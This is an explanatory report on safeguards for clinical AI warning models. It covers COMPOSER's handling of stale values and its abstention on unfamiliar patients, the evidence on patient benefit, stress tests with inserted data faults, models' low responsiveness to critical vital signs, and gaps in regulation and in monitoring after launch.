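### Before the model receives a value

A program should first check each value's unit and convert the value if the model expects a different one. If the unit is missing, the size of the value sometimes reveals it. For example, a body temperature of 98.6 can only be in Fahrenheit. But a blood glucose of 20 is dangerously high in mmol/L (about 360 mg/dL) and life-threateningly low in mg/dL. The program should treat such a value as missing and ask staff to check it, because a wrong guess would mistake one emergency for the opposite one.

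Unit conversion comes before the plausibility range check. In the reverse order, a program with Celsius limits would delete every temperature from a ward that records in Fahrenheit.

Next, the program checks how old the value is. With forward filling, a model can receive yesterday's blood pressure as if it were current. A simple safeguard is to mark values older than a set limit as missing.

COMPOSER, a model that estimates every hour whether a patient will develop sepsis, reduces the influence of old values gradually. Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues (2021), in *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say “I don’t know”*, describe how they built it at the University of California San Diego. The program standardises each measurement, so that 0 is the average in the training data, and multiplies it by a weight that shrinks with age:

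weight = 2 / (1 + e^(α² × age / 24))

The age is in hours, and training adjusts α separately for each variable. These are the weights for α = 1, the value at the start of training:

| Age of the value | Weight |
|---|---|
| 0 hours | 1.00 |
| 6 hours | 0.88 |
| 12 hours | 0.76 |
| 24 hours | 0.54 |
| 72 hours | 0.09 |

If a false potassium result stands for 12 hours, the model still receives about three quarters of the false deviation from the average just before the next result. True values also decay towards the average, so if a patient's potassium is dangerously high and nobody repeats the test, it looks only about half as abnormal after a day.

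The program also needs a minimum of recent data. COMPOSER fills gaps at the start of a stay with averages from the training data, so a patient with almost no measurements looks like an average patient. Shashikumar and colleagues warn that missing data can produce a low score and a false sense of safety. They started predictions two hours after arrival in the emergency department and four hours after arrival in intensive care, and excluded patients who had no heart rate or blood pressure by then. The equivalent rule in live use is to show no score until those readings arrive.

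### How COMPOSER recognises an unfamiliar patient

A record can pass all these checks and still be unlike anything in the training data. COMPOSER marks such cases as "indeterminate" and gives no risk score. It identifies them using conformal prediction, a statistical method that measures how unusual a new case is compared with stored ones.

A neural network first compresses the patient's measurements into 40 numbers. The researchers stored two sets of these 40-number lists from the training data, one from patients with sepsis and one from patients without it. For each new patient, the program then follows these steps:

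1. It calculates the cosine similarity between the new list and every stored list in a set. This is 1 if two lists point in the same direction and −1 if they point in opposite directions.
2. It adds up the similarities and reverses the sign, which gives a strangeness score.
3. It calculates the same score for each stored case by comparing it with the others.
4. It works out the share of stored cases that are at least as strange as the new patient.

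This share is the p-value:

p = (stored cases at least as strange as the new patient) / (all stored cases in the set)

If p is above 0.05 for either set, the program passes the patient to the part of the model that estimates risk. Suppose each set holds 200 cases, and six septic cases are at least as strange as the new patient, so p is 0.03 for the septic set. If 30 non-septic cases are at least as strange, p is 0.15 for the non-septic set and the patient gets a score. If only eight are, p is 0.04 and the result is "indeterminate".

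Cosine similarity compares the direction of two lists of numbers but not their magnitude. If one patient's 40 numbers are all ten times as large as another's, the program treats the two as identical. Conformal prediction that uses cosine similarity therefore can't replace the range check.

COMPOSER abstained about half as often in the hours when patients were developing sepsis as in other hours:

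| Setting | Abstained in septic hours | Abstained in other hours |
|---|---|---|
| Intensive care | 12.4–13.9% | 24.6–27.8% |
| Emergency department | 6.5–9.9% | 13.6–16.1% |

If the stored cases were a random sample of the training data, the program would reject at most about 5 percent of similar new patients. The rates are higher because the researchers selected the stored cases, trying different limits on missing data and prediction error and keeping the limits that gave the best results. This can exclude, for example, patients without sepsis to whom the model had given a high risk. COMPOSER may therefore also abstain on patients who resemble its past mistakes, even if their data are correct. Shashikumar and colleagues do not report how many of the rejected hours contained a data error.

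### Fewer false alarms, but why?

The researchers trained COMPOSER in San Diego and tested it on records from Emory University Hospital in Atlanta. In intensive care there, it gave 0.043 false alarms per patient-hour, compared with 0.296 for an ordinary neural network. In a full 20-bed unit, that is one false alarm about every 70 minutes instead of one about every 10 minutes. Its AUROC was 0.925, compared with 0.910 for the ordinary network.

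However, the ordinary network lacked both COMPOSER's treatment of old values and its ability to abstain, so the comparison can't show how much abstention contributed. The share of alarms that were correct was also similar, at 24.3 percent for COMPOSER and 23.0 percent for the other network. If both sets of figures count alarms in the same way, COMPOSER gave about 84 percent fewer correct alarms and 85 percent fewer false ones. It still gave a warning for 91 percent of the septic patients in that unit, so many of the lost alarms may have been repeat alarms for the same patients.

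### Which patients get no prediction

The patients with the most unusual data may be the sickest. Staff disconnect sensors during a resuscitation, a blood pH of 6.9 is rare in any training set, and a heart-lung machine changes the relationship between pulse and pressure. A model that abstains on unusual inputs can therefore give no warning when one matters most.

The figures for COMPOSER are fairly reassuring. In the typical test group, the program rejected every septic hour for only 1.1 percent of patients with sepsis. At that rate, it would have missed 87 of the 7,913 septic patients in Emory's intensive care units because of these rejections alone.

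But the study counted patients as septic only if staff took a blood culture and gave antibiotics for at least three consecutive days. As written, this rule would miss patients whose sepsis nobody suspected and some who died within the first two days. If the program abstained on these patients, the study would treat the abstentions as harmless because it would count the patients as not having sepsis.

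A hospital can measure the effect of abstaining by following up the patients who got no score. Suppose a model abstains on 100 of 1,000 patients, and 20 percent of those 100 die, compared with 8 percent of the rest. Then 20 of the 92 deaths, or 22 percent, occur among patients without a prediction, and the AUROC for the other 900 doesn't reflect them.

Staff also need to know what to do with an indeterminate result. Shashikumar and colleagues admit that this isn't obvious. They suggest separating indeterminate cases by risk score and by how much data is missing. The system could then, for example, recommend more laboratory tests when there are too few.

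Like COMPOSER, a 2025 successor rejects unfamiliar data, but it adds a second step for familiar data with an uncertain score. According to *Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system*, a language model then compares sepsis with conditions that resemble it, such as a blood clot in the lung or heart failure. Asking for more evidence helps when the inputs are sound but ambiguous, but not when the vital signs are wrong and the extra evidence repeats them.

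### Did patients benefit?

COMPOSER sent alerts to nurses in two San Diego emergency departments. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) compared 5,065 septic patients from the 705 days before COMPOSER's launch there with 1,152 from the 145 days after.

After COMPOSER's launch, 9.5 percent of septic patients died in hospital. A statistical model that allowed for earlier trends and differences between patients predicted that 11.4 percent would have died without it, with a 95 percent interval from 9.8 to 13.0. The researchers calculate that 22 more patients survived than expected. Staff also completed the recommended set of sepsis treatments for 53.4 percent of patients, compared with an expected 48.4 percent.

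The estimated benefit depends heavily on the predicted death rate without the alerts. Compared with the actual death rate before the launch, 10.3 percent, the fall is only 0.8 percentage points, or about nine patients, which could easily be due to chance. The prediction may still be right, because the statistical model accounts for seasons and changes in the patients, but nobody can check what would have happened without the alerts.

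The study was not randomised, and both departments started using the model, so there was no comparison group from the same months. Deaths fell significantly at only one of the two sites. The researchers did not measure harm to patients without sepsis, such as unnecessary antibiotics. They also give no figures on abstention, so the study can't show whether patients with an indeterminate result were worse off. The results support the alert system as a whole but are not evidence for the abstention step.

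### From the prediction to the alert

A system can wait for a second consecutive prediction above the threshold before it sends an alert. If isolated artefacts push one prediction in 50 over the threshold and these errors are independent, both predictions will be wrong in only one pair in 2,500. Forward filling breaks this independence because it can carry one false potassium result into every prediction until the next test. Waiting for a second prediction therefore works best for signals that the monitor updates often.

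Waiting for a second hourly prediction also delays the alarm. In the San Diego emergency department, COMPOSER's alarms came a median of 2.1 hours before doctors ordered antibiotics, and the wait would use up about half of that time. In intensive care, where the median was 12.2 hours, the delay would matter much less.

After an alarm, COMPOSER stays silent for six hours, so a false alarm can hide a real deterioration, as in the Swiss respiratory system. *P-WIN deployment*, which describes a warning model for children's intensive care, argues for counting every alert when judging how many false ones staff receive. Suppose 100 patients trigger alerts and 30 of them deteriorate. Counted by patient, 30 percent of the warnings are correct. If those 30 have two alerts each and the other 70 have five each, 60 of the 410 alerts are correct, or about 15 percent.

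### Watching the feed

Some faults affect many patients at once and are easier to see in the whole feed than in one record. In the Stanford system that Corbin and colleagues describe, one program saves every prediction with its inputs and the time, and a second later adds the outcome. A dashboard then shows the AUROC, the calibration, and the average inputs and predictions, overall and by patient group.

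A hospital using a model that predicts readmission within 30 days has to wait a month to learn whether today's predictions were right, but it can check the averages of the model's inputs immediately. If 5 percent of temperatures start arriving in Fahrenheit but labelled as Celsius, the average rises by about 3 degrees on the first day.

A hospital-wide average will not reveal a fault at one bed. If a frozen sensor sends a heart rate of exactly 84 for three hours, each time with a new timestamp, the readings pass the unit, range and age checks. A program can check for this lack of variation, because a real heart rate usually changes by a beat or two from minute to minute. It would need an exception for patients whose pacemaker sets a constant rate.

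Shashikumar and colleagues suggest using the weekly or monthly abstention rate as a trigger for updating the model. This rate also varies by chance, and it varies more when abstentions are concentrated in the same patients. A 20-bed unit with hourly predictions makes 3,360 predictions a week. If the usual abstention rate were 25 percent and the predictions were independent, chance would typically shift the weekly rate by less than 1 percentage point. But a patient's data tend to stay unusual from one hour to the next. If the unit had 40 patients in a week and the program abstained on either all or none of each patient's predictions, chance would typically shift the rate by about 7 points. In that case, a jump from 25 to 40 percent would be worth investigating, while a rise to 30 percent could be chance.

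*Operationalizing AI-Enabled Cardiovascular Biomarkers*, a 2026 proposal for managing clinical AI, recommends that hospitals reassess a model after its data feed changes or new devices arrive. It also recommends that hospitals keep their own record of which version is in use, even if a vendor supplies the updates. These recommendations are sensible, but the proposal does not test whether such reviews catch faults in time.

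When the feed fails, the system should remove the old score or show clearly when it was calculated. Otherwise staff may take last night's low risk for a current one. They can go back to calculating a simple score, such as NEWS2, from their own readings. For a partial failure, such as a lost connection to the laboratory, the hospital could keep a smaller reserve model that needs only vital signs. It would have to test that model as carefully as the main one.

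### Inserting faults on purpose

Safeguards may fail without anyone noticing, because most patients have no gross error in their data. In a stress test, researchers take stored records that the model has not seen, insert faults at a known rate, and compare the predictions with those for the original records. The next table gives a suggested test of this kind, with error rates for blood pressure and temperature close to those that O'Halloran and colleagues found in eICU monitor data.

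| Fault | How to insert it | What the system should do |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise | Add an error with a standard deviation of 10 mmHg to each blood pressure | Change few alerts |
| Spikes | Replace 0.85 percent of blood pressures with 290 or 0 | Delete the spikes and keep the risk about the same |
| Unit errors | Convert 3 percent of temperatures to Fahrenheit and keep the Celsius label | Convert them back or mark them as missing |
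| Frozen sensor | Repeat one heart rate for three hours with new timestamps | Flag the signal |
| Gaps | Remove all readings from the last 12 hours | Abstain, or show that the data are old |

The test has to include the filters, the abstention step and the alert rules as well as the model, because staff will use them together. Researchers should also repeat the test at several error rates and with faults concentrated in one ward, since real faults often cluster.

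The AUROC is a poor measure of the result. In a test on 10,000 patients, it might hardly change even if 40 alerts were added and 15 removed. The 15 patients who lost their alert would be the most important finding, and researchers should look at each of them. Researchers should also check the calibration, which noise can damage more than the ranking.

The noise experiments on MIMIC-IV and Pike's deletion of readings in eICU are recent tests of this kind, but neither covered a complete live system with its safeguards.

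### Does the risk rise when the patient gets worse?

A model could pass the stress test because its predictions barely change with the inputs, even when the patient's condition changes. Researchers therefore also need to check that the predicted risk rises when vital signs become critical. Pias, Afrose and colleagues (2025), in *Low responsiveness of machine learning models to critical or deteriorating health conditions*, call this responsiveness and distinguish it from robustness, which means that small disturbances do not change the prediction.

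Making a model robust to artefacts can also make it less responsive to real changes. One method limits how much the model's output may change for each unit of change in its input. Suppose flushing a line raises the recorded mean pressure from 75 to 290 mmHg, and developers want this spike to change the predicted risk by no more than 5 percentage points. The limit is then 5/215, or about 0.023 points per mmHg, so a real fall of 40 mmHg could raise the risk by less than 1 point. It is safer to remove the spike before it reaches the model and let the model react strongly to the remaining data.

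Pias and colleagues tested models that predict death in hospital from the first 48 hours of intensive care data. To create test cases, they took records of MIMIC-III patients who had survived with normal vital signs and replaced one or more vital signs with critical values. For example, a patient might breathe far too slowly for 48 hours while everything else stayed normal. They produced 177,507 cases and labelled those with lasting critical values as deaths, so a good model should give them a high risk. Here is the share of critical cases that three of the models recognised:

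| Model | One critical vital sign | Several critical vital signs |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 37.7% | 6.2% |
| Recurrent network | 37.8% | 45.7% |
| Recurrent network that first processes each measurement separately | 22.4% | 69.3% |

Pias and colleagues report that the models missed 66 percent of the injuries overall. The third model gave rapid breathing an average risk of 5 percent, far below its alert threshold of 22 percent, and hardly reacted to abnormal blood glucose. Its predictions for the Glasgow Coma Scale were inconsistent. A patient with full eye and speech scores but no movement got a risk of 1 percent, while the same patient with a better movement score got 58 percent.

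The researchers also created 12 cases in which one or more vital signs gradually worsened. Two doctors confirmed that these patients were at high risk. The three models detected 44 percent of these cases on average.

Logistic regression often fails because it fits a straight line, so if it learns that low blood pressure raises the risk, it must treat very high pressure as protective. With the slope from the earlier example, a pressure 100 mmHg above average lowers the log-odds of death by 4. When all six vital signs in the test were critically high, the logistic model predicted a lower risk than for the healthy patient in every case.

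More flexible models did better, but not consistently. A transformer, the type of network behind modern language models, predicted higher risk for both very low and very high systolic pressure, but not for very slow breathing or high fever. Random forests responded well to most vital signs but not to very fast breathing, while two kinds of boosted trees hardly responded at all. Giving the models more examples of deaths during training, or more weight to each death, did not solve the problem.

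Pias and colleagues blame a lack of extreme cases in the training data. Treatment may be another cause, because staff usually correct dangerously low blood glucose within minutes. Most patients who have it therefore survive, and a model can learn to assign it a low risk.

Uncleaned data may make this worse. If a patient's temperature is 32 °C but every other sign is normal, the cause could reasonably be a slipped probe. A model trained on records with many such errors may learn to ignore a single extreme value, and the test penalises this. The third model's results fit this explanation, since it recognised 69 percent of cases with several critical signs but only 22 percent of those with one. The logistic model shows the opposite pattern. Nobody has used this test to compare models trained on cleaned and uncleaned data.

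The 66 percent figure does not estimate how many real patients the models would miss. Hardly anyone breathes far too slowly for two days with normal oxygen and no treatment, and many patients with one abnormal vital sign survive. By one statistical measure, the invented cases with several critical signs were almost three times as far from the training data as ordinary test patients. The flat risk curves are more convincing evidence because they don't depend on the labels. A patient who breathes five times a minute should have a higher risk than the same patient breathing normally, whatever the true risk is.

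A model that abstains might mark many of these cases as indeterminate, which would be safer than reporting a low risk if staff notice it. A hospital can cover the rest by running fixed rules alongside the model, so that a low predicted risk never overrides a critical reading. For example, NEWS2 gives 3 points for a breathing rate of 8 or less, and that alone calls for an urgent review.

### What researchers and manufacturers must document

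Under TRIPOD+AI, a 2024 checklist for papers on prediction models, researchers should describe how they prepared the data and checked their quality, how they handled missing values, and how users should deal with poor or missing inputs when the model is in use. Journals can ask for the checklist, but it has no legal force. A paper can comply even if it reports that no data checks were done. As *Application of artificial intelligence in the diagnosis and treatment of thyroid cancer* points out, such checklists make studies more transparent but don't establish that their methods are good.

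Article 10 of the European Union's AI Act applies to high-risk systems, which include AI in medical devices that need an outside assessment before sale. Their training and testing data must be relevant, representative and "to the best extent possible, free of errors and complete", in view of the system's purpose. This does not plainly forbid training on uncleaned data. A manufacturer could argue that records with the same faults as the live feed best represent the setting, but it would have to document that choice and look for gaps and biases. Errors in live use fall mainly under Article 15, which requires systems to be as resilient as possible to faults and mentions backup plans as one way to do so.

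The Act originally set August 2027 as the date when these duties would start to apply to AI in medical devices. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying this until August 2028 at the latest. Manufacturers need to check which date is in force.

### What hospitals do after launch

There is little evidence that hospitals routinely watch for bad inputs once a model is running. *Monitoring performance of clinical artificial intelligence in health care* reviewed 39 publications on monitoring. About a third were opinion pieces or narrative reviews, and another third were simulations. The review found only one guideline, which gave limited advice on metrics and statistical methods. Most publications used standard measures such as the AUROC and sensitivity, and few justified the choice. These measures can be calculated only when outcomes are known, so they can detect a broken data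 feed only after patients have received wrong predictions.

*Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI*, a 2026 review of earlier reviews, concluded that researchers now need to show how to monitor models rather than argue that monitoring is desirable. This includes showing which measurements should trigger action and how to check calibration when outcomes are late or rare.

*AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight* (Yesil, 2026) summarises a review of 12 studies. None reported a formal way for clinicians to keep overseeing the AI after launch, though doctors had taken part in development and testing in nearly all. Yesil doesn't name the review, and some studies may have had oversight they didn't report, so the evidence is weaker than the title suggests.

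Other reviews show similar gaps. *AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems in Primary Care* covered 11 studies. Two had planned in advance how to monitor harm to patients, four described safeguards such as human review or automatic checks of severe alerts, and three reported errors or malfunctions. None reported how often clinicians agreed with the system or overrode it, although frequent overrides can be an early sign of bad inputs.

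Few AI medical devices have been tested on patient outcomes. In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Lunde (2026) searched for studies of every AI device that the FDA had cleared by December 2025. Lunde linked 34 of them to registered prospective trials, and only three had results on outcomes such as death or readmission. Many of the devices are imaging products, so these counts are weak evidence about hospital warning models in particular.

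Nurses and doctors are often the only people who can tell that a probe has slipped or a line has clotted. But Evans (2026) reviewed 32 frameworks and guidelines for clinical prediction tools, and none suggested involving clinicians in preparing the data or monitoring the tool after launch.
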